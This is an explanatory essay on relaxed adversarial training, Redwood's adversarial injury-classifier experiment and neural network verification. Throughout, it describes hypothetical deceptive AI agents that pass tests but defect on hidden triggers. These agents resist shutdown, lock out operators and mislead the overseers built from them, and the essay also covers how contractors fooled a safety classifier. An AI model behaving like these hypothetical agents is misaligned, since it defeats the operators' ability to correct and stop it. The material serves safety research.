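# Relaxed adversarial training and mechanistic anomaly detection: guarantees about AI behavior beyond tested inputs

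## What passing every test leaves open

Relaxed adversarial training and mechanistic anomaly detection are two families of proposals in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Developers test a model by running it on inputs and checking the outputs, but they can try only a tiny share of the inputs it will receive in use, and a model that does well on those can still fail badly on others. Both families try to cover the untested inputs by examining the computation inside the model as well as its outputs.

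Suppose an AI agent administers a company's servers and should halt whenever its operators send a stop command. During testing they send the command a million times, in every circumstance they can think of, and the agent halts every time. How confident should they be that it will halt next year, in the middle of a task unlike any in the test set?

What passing every test leaves open depends first on what counts as a failure. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) uses a notion of acceptable behavior from Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who mentored the work. Christiano sets two conditions on it. People could be content with a model that always behaved acceptably and also earned a high reward on average, and requiring a model always to behave acceptably would not make a hard problem much harder. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, and so does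 doing nothing of interest. The server agent that deletes the wrong log file because it misread a request has behaved acceptably, but an agent that disables the channel carrying the stop command clearly has not. The notion is deliberately narrow because nobody can guarantee that a model will be right about everything, whereas a model could plausibly never resist shutdown and still do its other work nearly as well.

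### An optimizer inside the model

The way networks are trained gives reason to suspect the server agent of something worse than an occasional glitch. Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall short of what the developers asked for. The loss constrains the outputs on training data but leaves open which computation produces them.

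*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers the case in which that computation is itself a search. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Behavior alone can't show whether a system is an optimizer, because the definition depends on internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is an optimizer because it searches over parameters. The network it finds may also be an optimizer, for instance one that predicts the outcomes of several plans and picks the best. The paper calls such a network a "mesa-optimizer"; a plainer name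 is "inner optimizer". Both terms refer to the whole network running a search algorithm, and the paper warns against picturing a smaller agent inside it.

Programmers write the training objective, but the inner objective is whatever gradient descent happened to find that gave good results in training. In the paper's toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward on every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, an agent with the second objective will still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

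The agent's obedience to stop commands is ambiguous in the same way. Its record fits the objective "halt when the operators ask", but it also fits "halt whenever refusal would lead to retraining". Refusal in a test always leads to retraining, so both objectives produce the same million halts. Alignment researchers call an agent with the second objective deceptive, because it performs well in training in order to get through training unmodified.

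This argument does not show that such an agent is likely. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers in their sense, and they leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent, unsafe objective. Their case rests on definitions, toy examples and an analogy with evolution that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny. It does show that test results cannot distinguish the two objectives, because an agent with either one would produce the same results.

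### What a clean record is worth

Developers might make claims of three strengths about the agent. An average-case claim is that failures are rare on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A tested worst-case claim is that someone searched hard for an input on which the agent fails and found none, so its strength depends on the quality of the search. An all-inputs claim is that no such input exists. If a failure can't be undone, the all-inputs claim is the one worth having. Penalizing unacceptable behavior in the loss supports only the average-case claim, as Hubinger points out, and not even that once the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution.

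The average-case claim still has some value, and he works out how much. Suppose that stop commands in testing and in use are independent draws from one and the same source, and that the agent halts with the same unknown probability *p* each time. (Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed, or iid.) Before any testing, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* halts in *n* trials, Bayes' rule gives *p* the density (*n* + 1)*pⁿ*, which piles up close to 1. The chance that the agent also halts on each of the next *m* commands is *pᵐ* averaged over that density, which comes to (*n* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1). The chance of at least one refusal is whatever is left:

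*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

If an agent obeys stop commands in all of a million tests and then receives 10,000 in deployment, it has about a 1% chance of refusing at least one. If it receives a million, the chance is about 50%. Keeping the risk at 1% takes roughly 99 tests for every stop command in deployment, which is hard to achieve for a heavily used product.

The figure is pessimistic in that a uniform prior gives serious weight to agents that refuse half the time, while a developer may have good reason to think random refusals are much rarer. The risk is also lower if the operators can survive one refusal, for example by cutting the power, and only a second would be a disaster. Hubinger approximates the risk in that case as the square of the original probability, so a 1% risk becomes about one in 10,000.

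Nearly the same bound applies to a hostile agent, provided it cannot tell tests from deployment. If an inner optimizer gains by refusing at least once in deployment, but the developers will retrain it if it refuses even once in testing, its best policy is to refuse at random, very rarely. The chance of a clean test record followed by at least one refusal in deployment is *pⁿ*(1 − *pᵐ*). Choosing *p* to maximize this gives a probability of refusal in deployment of *m*/(*m* + *n*), nearly the same as for a random fault. However, the bound treats all refusals equally, and Hubinger notes that an agent might save them for the inputs where they do the most damage.

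The bound does not hold for an agent that recognizes deployment. Such an agent has one probability of halting for commands that look like tests and another for commands that look real, and the million trials are evidence about only the first. The second could be zero, and more testing of the same kind would not help, because increasing *n* only adds evidence about the first.

Hubinger calls this pattern conditional defection. The model behaves acceptably until it meets a condition that signals deployment or opportunity. The condition can be as ordinary as the date. For example, a model trained on web text could misbehave only when its input shows that the year is 2030. Restoring the iid assumption would mean removing every detectable difference between training and deployment while the model is looking for one. Hubinger's argument is theoretical, and the post describes no trained model that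 behaved this way. The argument still shows that the percentages above depend on an assumption that the most worrying kind of agent would break.

### Hunting for failures, and the Redwood experiment

The natural next step after random sampling is adversarial training. An adversary (a person, a program or another model) searches for concrete inputs on which the model fails, the developers train the model on those inputs, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary eventually finds no more failures, the developers have a tested worst-case claim.

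Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to make this very reliable in 2022. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues used a deliberately simple stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to introduce a new physical injury to any character. A second model, a classifier with 304 million parameters, scored each proposed sentence for injury and blocked those above a threshold. A sentence that introduced a new injury but got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe.

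The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages by hand, watching the classifier's score as they edited, and submitted those that scored below 0.05. In the second, the team used GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful passages. For the third, the team built a tool that highlighted the words with the most effect on the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool offered plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. The three rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples.

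Afterwards the classifier was harder to fool:

| Average time to find one adversarial example | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Contractors without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training made no difference on ordinary text. In a random test set of about 100,000 passages, 2,447 were injurious, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them, including the version with no adversarial training. Most of that reliability came from the strict threshold. The team could set it so that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences without readers noticing any real drop in the quality of the stories.

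In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Ziegler suggested that both measurements matter because they loosely match two strategies open to a deceptive model. The model could wait for a striking sign that it is in deployment, which the attack times are meant to capture, or it could fail at random at a very low rate, which the random test set is meant to capture. On that reading, the experiment made modest progress against the first strategy and no measurable progress against the second. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing".

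Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), gave the team's harsher reassessment in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. He wrote that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that the original announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague needed only about 40 minutes with the tool to produce a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies on the spot, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier had never trained on anything so blatant. Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of that particular style of attack, without becoming more robust elsewhere. He expected this problem to persist with far more capable models, which may resist an attack only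 because they have learned to spot it.

He did not count the project as a demonstrated negative result either, and that seems right. The classifier was too small to fit even the adversarial examples it had trained on, and the team updated it only once while collecting attacks with the final tool. The injury task also doesn't match the worry about inner optimizers. A small classifier that lets an injury through has usually just failed to understand the sentence, which in Hubinger's terms is an honest mistake. The server agent that resists shutdown would fail because of what it can do, and the injury task had no failures of that kind.

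### A trigger that no adversary can produce

A better-run project would have helped with most of these defects, but Christiano gives an example in which no amount of effort would help. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes that was part of a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published its factors, though somebody probably will one day. Suppose the server agent halts on command unless its input contains those factors, in which case it locks the operators out. The agent can check for the factors by multiplying two numbers, but the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to trigger the behavior in training.

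Even an adversary that read the agent's code and understood exactly what the agent would do and when would have no input to add to the training set, because it could not find the factors. The agent would pass all of the developers' tests, then defect some years later when it processed a news story that contained the factors.

As Hubinger observes, the trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to produce. RSA-2048 is known to have factors, so an adversary can at least show that a dangerous input exists. If the agent instead waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, the adversary cannot show even that, because such a proof may not exist.

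These triggers are contrived, and a real inner optimizer would more likely rely on something messy, such as the date or whether inputs look like real user traffic. But the same difficulty applies, because developers cannot write out next year's inputs in full detail, just as they cannot factor RSA-2048.

One response is to let the adversary propose pseudo-inputs as well as working inputs. A pseudo-input is a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", or an internal state that stands in for such an input. The developers penalize the agent if it would misbehave there. The other response is to monitor the agent's mechanism while it runs, without trying to find the trigger in advance. When an input did contain the factors, the comparison with RSA-2048 would determine the agent's output for the first time. A detector with a model of what caused the million earlier halts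 could flag the refusal as a mechanistic anomaly, an output with a different internal cause, before anyone acted on it.

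## Searching over descriptions of inputs: the case for relaxed adversarial training

Christiano addresses the RSA-2048 trigger by letting the adversary propose a pseudo-input, the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", which it can write without knowing the factors. An overseer then uses what it knows about the agent's internals to determine whether the agent would lock out its operators on an input that fits the description. If so, training penalizes the agent just as it would for a failure on a real input.

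Relaxed adversarial training depends heavily on which descriptions, or pseudo-inputs, the adversary may offer. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger cites two requirements from Christiano. It should be easy for a good agent to avoid unacceptable behavior on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input that exposes a bad agent.

These requirements conflict. If the adversary may offer only descriptions that it can turn into actual text, a good agent is safe from unfair penalties, but the agent with the RSA trigger also escapes detection. If the adversary may offer any description, it can catch the RSA agent, but it can also get every other agent penalized. For example, it could offer the description "an input that makes the agent resist shutdown". Even an obedient agent would, by definition, resist shutdown on such an input, so no amount of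 training could prevent the penalty.

Christiano therefore allowed descriptions of the form "an input that contains X", which leave the agent's response open, so a good agent can respond well. He ruled out descriptions like "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", because they already include the bad response.

### From a verdict to a probability

Hubinger begins by writing Christiano's version as a formula. Call the agent *M*. Most of the work falls to Amp(*M*), an amplified version of *M*, which in the simplest case is a person who answers questions and can consult *M* while doing so. The adversary, Adv(*M*), is Amp(*M*) answering the question of which pseudo-input is most likely to make *M* do something unacceptable. The checker, *C*, is Amp(*M*) answering whether *M* is unacceptable on a given pseudo-input, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The penalty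 is the checker's verdict on the adversary's proposal:

penalty = *C*(*M*, Adv(*M*))

The overseer consults the agent it is judging to access what the agent knows. To find the RSA trigger, the person might ask one copy of *M* to list every large constant in the code and another to trace what happens when a comparison with one of those constants succeeds, then combine the answers.

Hubinger finds two faults with this version. Once the adversary can use very general descriptions, a rule that excludes the unfair ones is awkward to write. The yes-or-no verdict is also too crude, because it treats a situation that will almost never arise like one that arises every day. He replaces the verdict with a probability. Let α be a description, treated as a test that any input either passes or fails. The new penalty is

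*P*(α holds in deployment) × *P*(*M* is unacceptable | α holds in deployment)

where the adversary chooses α and Amp(*M*) estimates both probabilities.

For the RSA agent, suppose (with made-up numbers) that the overseer thinks one deployment input in 10,000 will contain the factors, and that the agent would lock out its operators on 90% of those inputs. The penalty is then 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 per input, or 90 expected failures in a million inputs. A search over concrete inputs would find none of these failures as long as nobody can factor the number.

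The average of 90 can mislead, though, because the failures would come all together or not at all. The one-in-10,000 figure might come from a 1% chance that somebody publishes the factors before the agent goes into service, after which 1% of inputs would contain them. There is then a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of about 9,000. If even one lockout would be a disaster, the 1% chance matters rather than the average. Hubinger gives a variant for this case in a footnote, which treats deployment as a fixed set of inputs and uses the probability that at least one of them causes trouble.

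The new penalty also removes the need for an exclusion rule. The description "an input that makes the agent resist shutdown" now gets a score equal to its own probability times 1, which is the chance that the agent resists shutdown on a deployment input. That chance is close to zero for a good agent, so the adversary can be allowed to propose this description.

Whether an agent would misbehave on seeing the factors is a fact about its code, and ordinary probability theory has no standard way to assign probabilities to facts that a person could in principle compute. Hubinger suggests asking the overseer how much it would pay for a contract that returns $1 if the description holds and the agent misbehaves, with a full refund if the description doesn't hold. The break-even price serves as the conditional probability.

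A commenter on the post noticed a circularity in the other factor, the chance that the description holds in deployment. Deployment depends partly on the agent that training produces, and training depends on what the adversary proposes. If the adversary proposes a bad situation, training may remove it, which makes it less likely to arise, so the adversary has less reason to propose it, and so on with no obvious stable point. The commenter suggested asking what would happen if training stopped now and the developers deployed the agent as it is. This removes the circularity, but the overseer must then reason about a deployment that will never take place.

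### When the product equals the risk

Multiplying the two factors gives the probability that an input fits the description and the agent fails on it, so the product cannot exceed the agent's true failure rate for any description. Hubinger approximates that rate with the largest product over all available descriptions.

In a footnote he states that the approximation is exact if and only if some available description picks out precisely the inputs on which the agent fails. Another commenter pointed out that the "only if" is wrong. For a description that fits every input, the first factor is 1 and the second is the overall failure rate, so the product is exact even though the description singles out nothing. The approximation is exact if and only if the description with the largest product covers all the failures, no matter how many harmless inputs it also covers.

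The corrected condition also shows when the penalty will be too low. Suppose the server agent has 1,000 unrelated triggers, each causing one failure in ten million inputs. A description of any one trigger gives a product of 0.0000001, but the true failure rate is 0.0001, a thousand times higher. An adversary limited to short descriptions of the form "contains X" would report the lower figure.

A broader description fixes this in principle, and the broadest one, "any input at all", always gives the right answer. But with a description that broad, estimating the second factor means estimating how often the agent fails overall, which is the original problem. With a narrow description like "contains the factors of RSA-2048", the overseer knows to look at one comparison in the code. In practice, the adversary has to find descriptions broad enough to cover most of the failures but narrow enough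 for the overseer to check.

### An overseer made from the agent it oversees

The adversary, the checker and the probability estimates all come from Amp(*M*), which consults *M*. If *M* is deceptive, it may mislead the overseer that is evaluating it, for example by leaving out a constant when the person asks for a list of large ones.

Hubinger splits this difficulty into two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep Amp(*M*) acceptable when *M* isn't. The oversight problem is how an acceptable Amp(*M*) could turn an unacceptable *M* into an acceptable one.

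He only partly answers the recursion problem. He expects that people will have to be part of Amp(*M*), at least early on, to keep it more aligned and more capable than *M* alone. The guarantee also only has to hold for the models that training passes through, so it doesn't matter if a sufficiently bad agent could corrupt its overseer, as long as training never produces one.

Developers can arrange this by building the overseer from an older version of the agent that they already trust. Let *r* be the smallest number of training steps after which a newer version could fool that overseer. The developers train for *r* − 1 steps and save each version. The old overseer then runs a binary search through the saved versions. It examines the middle one, decides whether the trouble started before or after it, and repeats on the remaining half. With about 1,000 saved versions, this takes around ten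 examinations. The developers then go back to just before the trouble started and retrain from there in a way that fixes it.

The agent may well turn bad within the *r* − 1 steps, since *r* measures how long it would take to become good enough at hiding this. That makes the plan less demanding than it first looks, but Hubinger gives no method for measuring *r*, and a sudden jump in the agent's abilities could reduce *r* without warning. The plan also relies on each approved version of the agent to approve later ones, so it needs a trustworthy version to begin with, and one wrong approval could undermine every approval after it.

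### Four conditions, and the value of doubt

Hubinger sets out four conditions for the oversight problem. Here ε is the largest chance of unacceptable behavior in deployment that the developers will tolerate.

1. If the overseer estimates the chance to be below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If the chance for a bad agent is above ε, some description exists that would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
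4. There is a good agent, not too hard to find, for which the overseer can be confident that the chance is below ε.

The overseer has to be able to recognize unacceptable behavior for its low estimates to be right. Hubinger thinks it could learn to do this if the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior is clear enough. A commenter was less sure, because people would have to make value judgments in advance about situations they may not understand. The commenter suggested that acceptable behavior might have to include staying responsive to later feedback, so that people wouldn't need to settle every question before deployment.

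The overseer also has to know roughly what deployment will look like. This is a risk because the overseer consists partly of the agent, and an agent that knows more about how deployment differs from training can better choose when to misbehave. Hubinger thinks the requirement is milder than it sounds, because the overseer can be quite unsure how often most descriptions will hold, as long as the combined estimate can still fall below ε.

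An even harder task for the overseer is predicting how the agent would behave on inputs that nobody can produce. Hubinger argues that this may be manageable because the overseer only has to determine whether the agent fails on those inputs. The overseer can ignore any condition that the agent can't detect, because it shouldn't affect the agent's behavior. An amplified version of the agent should also know about any condition that the agent knows how to detect. This argument works well for the RSA trigger, where the test is already in the agent's code, but less well for an agent that would learn to recognize the relevant condition only later.

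The overseer only needs to avoid becoming confident that a bad agent is good, which is easier than showing that the agent is bad. Hubinger assumes that the overseer is highly uncertain by default and stays uncertain about any agent whose workings it can't follow. Suppose it gives an unknown agent a 1% chance of unacceptable behavior in deployment, while the developers will tolerate at most one in a million. An opaque agent's estimated risk is then 10,000 times the limit before the adversary has found anything specific. To secure a penalty, the adversary only has to name a plausible failure that the visible parts of the agent don't rule out.

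Obscurity therefore doesn't help a deceptive agent. To pass, it would have to look transparent while hiding the trigger, and the overseer's tools would have to be good enough to prevent that. Hubinger mentions an especially difficult case, in which the agent has learned a model of what the overseer considers unacceptable and uses it to choose failures the overseer won't object to. He suggests that a record of how this model developed during training would help the overseer check it.

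The overseer doubts good agents by default too, which makes the fourth condition harder to meet. Its estimate also starts at 1% for a perfectly obedient agent whose workings nobody can follow, and something has to bring that down to one in a million. The agent must also be competitive, performing about as well as the agent the developers would otherwise have trained, at not much greater cost. Hubinger expects a good agent to help by trying to make itself transparent, but its efforts may not be enough.

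He considers the existence of such an agent the most critical of the four conditions, and an example supports him. An overseer that always gives every agent a 1% chance of failure would meet the first three. It never makes a low estimate, so it never makes one that is wrong. It already puts every bad agent over the limit, and the adversary can easily keep its estimate there. But because it puts every other agent over the limit too, the developers could never deploy anything.

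The proposal then depends on transparency, meaning how well an overseer can understand what is going on inside the agent. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger concludes that the proposal should mostly work if a good agent can become transparent enough without losing much performance, and that it has little chance otherwise. The overseer would need more information about *M* than *M* has about itself. He thinks achieving this will probably require some combination of examining the agent after training, rewarding it for being transparent during training, and choosing an architecture that is easier to read from the start.

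He also says such tools should let the overseer find out what the agent knows about the world, including knowledge that never shows up in its outputs, and which factors most affect its decisions. The overseer should be able to predict broadly what the agent would do in situations that nobody can construct and, if the agent runs an internal search, find out what the search is looking for. For the RSA agent, knowing what its decisions depend on might be enough, since a good tool would show that its obedience depends on the RSA factors being absent.

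A less demanding partial measure is to train several agents and act only when all of them agree. One good agent is then enough to block an unacceptable output. Hubinger points out that this helps only if each agent's chance of being good is fairly independent of the others', which could be hard to arrange. Agents with the same training data and architecture may well turn out bad for the same reason.

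### Describing a failure before it happens

The RSA trigger works because checking the factors is easier than producing them. A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that searching over descriptions may have the same imbalance. The adversary has to think of the dangerous situation in advance, while the agent only has to recognize it when it arrives. The agent may not know beforehand that the situation would make it misbehave.

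The commenter also offers a partial answer. An agent waiting for a signal has already worked out, in some form, what the signal is. With enough transparency into the agent, the adversary can find the signal there instead of having to invent it. This answer fits the RSA trigger exactly, and it would also fit an agent that has decided to misbehave once the year is 2030.

The answer does not cover what Hubinger calls suboptimality alignment, in which an agent behaves well only because of a gap or mistake in its reasoning. Hubinger had pointed to this case when the commenter raised the objection with him. Suppose the server agent would resist replacement if it thought about it, but has never come across the idea that operators replace agents. Then it learns from a maintenance log that they do, and decides to resist. Until then, its code contained no plan or trigger for the adversary to find.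 The adversary would have had to reach the agent's conclusion before the agent did, and do the same for every other piece of information the agent might receive.

Hubinger considers this a hard case and adds that other AI systems might deliberately look for situations that make such an agent behave badly. The overseer's default doubt may help somewhat, since a careful overseer should hesitate to approve an agent whose good behavior depends on not yet having thought of something. But there are things almost any capable agent hasn't yet thought of, so an overseer that doubted every such agent for this reason would again approve nothing.

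### Moving the work to the probability estimates

Christiano considered getting a good adversary the most fundamental obstacle to his version of the proposal. The revised penalty makes that obstacle look smaller than it is, but as Hubinger writes, "The work still has to happen somewhere". The adversary can now answer every request with "an input on which the agent is unacceptable", in which case the first factor is the failure rate itself and the adversary has contributed nothing.

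Hubinger gives two reasons to keep an adversary rather than ask the overseer for the failure rate directly. First, the developers can require the adversary's proposals to be in a form that is easy to check, so that the overseer has a specific claim to examine. Second, training can reward the adversary for describing inputs on which the agent is likely to fail, which provides a learning signal beyond the one from amplification.

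He also sketches an adversary that is a separate system and only proves theorems. It would choose an assumption α and prove that, if α is true, *M* is unacceptable on some input. Its reward would depend on how probable α is. This approach handles the agent that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the adversary would only have to show that if such a proof exists, some input makes the agent behave unacceptably. The overseer would then only have to judge how likely the assumption is. The drawback is that the developers would also need a reason to trust the adversary, although a system that sees only mathematics may have little opportunity to learn complex deception.

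The objection is right that the work has moved, which is progress only if the new work is easier. For the RSA agent it clearly is, because nobody can produce the factors, but estimating that the agent would fail 90% of the time requires only a careful reading of its code. The advantage is much less clear for an agent that reacts to the general feel of real user traffic. No single comparison in the code would settle the question, and the overseer would have to reliably estimate the probability of behavior it has never observed.

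### Knowing that the search is complete

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a more general doubt about Christiano's hopes for worst-case guarantees. An adversary has to find every way an agent could fail, because any one it misses could lead to a catastrophe. Shah thought it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could be good enough, but he doubted that anyone could have a strong argument that it would find every potential problem. He had the same doubt about transparency tools, since there is probably no guarantee that they would show every failure in a form people understand. He still wanted the research to go ahead, because it would remove some failures.

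Christiano gives an example of how bad this could get. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds of searching to find the *N*th failure. A search of about 24 days finds 21 failures. A search a thousand times longer finds only about ten more, and the agent will encounter far more situations in the world than any search can cover. If no failures turn up late in the search, that shows only that the next one would take a long time to find. Redwood's injury classifier, which still had a glaring failure after all its retraining, is a small practical example of a similar problem.

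Descriptions improve these odds, because a single one, such as "contains the factors of RSA-2048", covers an enormous number of concrete inputs. But they don't show that the list of descriptions is complete. The better reply to Shah is that the overseer in Hubinger's scheme should doubt the agent by default, so a failed search is not enough to reassure it. The overseer should conclude that the agent behaves acceptably on a pseudo-input only if the agent is transparent enough that the overseer would have detected any unacceptable behavior there.

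That answers the worry about running out of ideas, because the overseer can withhold approval without having imagined every failure. But it doesn't answer Shah's doubt about the tools. To approve anything, the overseer needs good reason to believe that its tools miss almost nothing, and very good reason if the tolerance is one in a million. Hubinger offers no argument that such tools exist, and he describes his work as a way of finding out what they would have to do. The scheme still works as a list of requirements for transparency research, but it can't guarantee an agent's behavior if nobody can establish how reliable the tools are.

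### From proposal to practice

Hubinger seems to have moved away from preferring pseudo-inputs. One commenter reports that he had come to favor inspecting the agent directly for some property. In a reply under the post to a worry about agents that merely overfit to the penalty, Hubinger gives myopia as an example of an easy-to-verify condition that would rule out deception. A myopic agent, roughly speaking, cares only about its immediate task, so it has no reason to behave well now in order to misbehave later. With this approach, developers would not need to search for descriptions of inputs, but they would still need tools that can verify the property.

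The two 2025 research agendas below treat relaxed adversarial training as an idea to develop or build on, and neither describes a complete system with an amplified overseer, an adversary that offers descriptions, and calibrated probabilities for both factors. *Learning Theory*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in August 2025, lists it alongside latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's hidden activations, as a possible alternative to ordinary adversarial training. The institute asks whether these ideas can become practical methods that reliably remove backdoors planted through poisoned training data, or that resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) not used in training. The wording suggests that the institute knew of no satisfactory version at the time. Success on either test would fall well short of showing that an agent's chance of failure is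 below one in a million.

AISI lists a closely related problem, "eliciting bad contexts", which is to determine whether an AI system contains enough information for someone to construct the contexts in which it would behave maliciously. Hubinger's adversary has nearly the same job, but here the result should be a usable context, which developers could add to training data to make it more like deployment. The institute asks whether there is a simplified mathematical setting in which this is possible in a nontrivial way. If no such setting exists, it would seem much less likely that an adversary can find a trigger by examining the agent.

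Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the technical safety research the foundation wanted to fund, recommends Christiano's and Hubinger's work as related reading, but the foundation was most interested in methods that avoid searching over text altogether. Several of its examples were methods that search the model's hidden activations for states that produce the bad behavior. The foundation expects that searching thoroughly for all the inputs that cause misbehavior, "or even classes of inputs", may eventually become infeasible. A description such as "an input that contains X" picks out a class of inputs, so this doubt applies to relaxed adversarial training too.

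## Searching over hidden activations: proofs and latent adversarial training

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers between the input and the output are the network's hidden activations, and all the activations at one layer make up that layer's hidden state. An adversary can use a hidden state, instead of a description in words, as a pseudo-input. It sets the activations to chosen values, runs the remaining layers and looks at the output. The agent's own later layers compute how it would behave, so nobody has to estimate it.

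Searching over hidden activations is well suited to the RSA-2048 trigger. Some activation in the server agent presumably indicates whether the input contains the factors. An adversary that turns this activation on directly can cause the lockout without factoring RSA-2048.

To prove that no input makes the agent misbehave, the adversary has to search a set that contains every hidden state real inputs can produce, and it has to cover the whole set. A limit on behavior established by such a search is a sound bound. A search that breaks either condition may still find failures to train on, which is the idea behind latent adversarial training, but it proves nothing if it finds none.

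### Allowing attacks that could never happen

Giving the adversary more options could make safety easier to prove. Christiano explains this by comparing what each side has to produce. The adversary needs only one bad input, while the developers have to show that there are none. They could check every input, but most networks have far too many. If they let the adversary use a larger set of attacks, including impossible ones, that set may have a simpler shape, so that a short argument covers all of it. If nothing in the larger set makes the network fail, no real input does either. The drawback is that the adversary may now succeed with an attack that could never happen.

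A network with two hidden units illustrates both the benefit and the drawback of searching over hidden activations. The input is a number *x* between −1 and 1. Each unit computes max(0, *x*), which is *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the difference between the two units' values, which is always 0.

A verifier that bounds each unit separately finds that each lies between 0 and 1. It then searches the whole square of pairs, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), over which the difference ranges from −1 to 1. If the output must never exceed 1.5 in size, no pair in the square breaks the limit. The square contains every pair that a real input can produce, so the verifier certifies the network. If the limit is 0.5, the verifier raises a false alarm because the pair (1, 0) breaks the limit, even though no input can produce that pair.

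Now let the output be the sum of the two units, and suppose the adversary searches only near a state the network actually reaches. For any *x* at or below 0, the hidden state is (0, 0). If the adversary may move each unit by up to 0.2, an exhaustive search would show that the sum can't exceed 0.4. But when *x* is 1, both units equal 1 and the sum is 2. The search leaves out every state produced by inputs above 0.2, so the limit of 0.4 guarantees nothing about those inputs.

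The server agent could cause a false alarm too. Suppose the verifier can establish only that the activation for the RSA factors lies between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The searched set then includes 1, and the verifier correctly reports that the agent might lock out its operators, although nobody has factored RSA-2048. If RSA-2048 in the agent's code were replaced with a prime, which has no factors except itself and 1, the check for two smaller factors could never succeed and the agent would be harmless. The verifier would still raise the alarm, because its interval would still be 0 to 1. The developers would have to tighten the bound or train the agent to drop the useless check.

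### Pushing bounds through a network

Interval bound propagation applies the square's reasoning to a whole network, one layer at a time. The verifier starts with a range for each input. For a unit that computes a weighted sum, it finds an upper bound by using the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find a lower bound. For a unit that computes max(0, *z*), it applies the function to both ends of the range. Each range contains every value its unit can take, so the final range is a sound bound on the output.

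The ranges can grow quickly, because the verifier forgets that units depend on the same input. Linear bound propagation keeps some of this dependence by bounding each unit between two straight lines. In the two-unit network, max(0, *x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and it never falls below the line *αx* for any *α* between 0 and 1. The difference between the units is therefore at most

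(*x* + 1)/2 − *αx*

With *α* = 1/2 the *x* terms cancel, so the difference is at most 1/2 for every input. By symmetry it is also at least −1/2. These bounds are just tight enough to certify the limit of 0.5 that caused a false alarm before.

A limit of 0.4 would still cause one, but the verifier can remove it by splitting the problem at *x* = 0. Both units equal 0 when *x* is below 0 and equal *x* when it is above 0, so their difference is 0 in each half, and the two halves cover every input. This technique, called branch and bound, may run out of time on a large network because the number of cases can double with every unit the verifier splits.

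### What verifiers could handle by 2026

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 neural network verification competition, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the tools and the problems they were tested on. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and nothing for running out of time, but it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. One entrant, SobolBox, mainly sampled inputs and then improved the most extreme results. Its developer describes its "no violation" verdict as high-confidence but unsound, because sampling isn't exhaustive.

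The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tools had to determine whether changing parts of an image, from a single pixel up to the entire image, could change the network's answer. The network's inclusion doesn't show that any tool solved this problem. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share the basic architecture of language models, used networks of only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its proposers had cut the number of layers to two or three because transformers are hard to verify. The one language task used a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs.

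Many of the properties concerned small changes around a known input. Others covered a wider range of inputs to a small system, and included collision avoidance for aircraft, the stability of a controller, and limits on a power grid. All of them could be written as inequalities between the network's numerical inputs and outputs.

Verifiers can handle much larger networks if developers design the networks to be verified. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified image classifiers with one and two billion parameters. It used a Lipschitz bound, which limits how far the output can move when the input moves a given distance. For example, a two-class network might choose the class by the sign of its score *f*(*x*). If the bound is *K*, no change to the input smaller than |*f*(*x*)|/*K* can flip the answer.

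The bounds of successive layers multiply, so a network of 32 layers, each with a bound of 2, has a total bound of more than four billion. This makes the certified distance useless. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by building the network from operations that never increase distances, such as rotations and shifts, so the total stays at 1.

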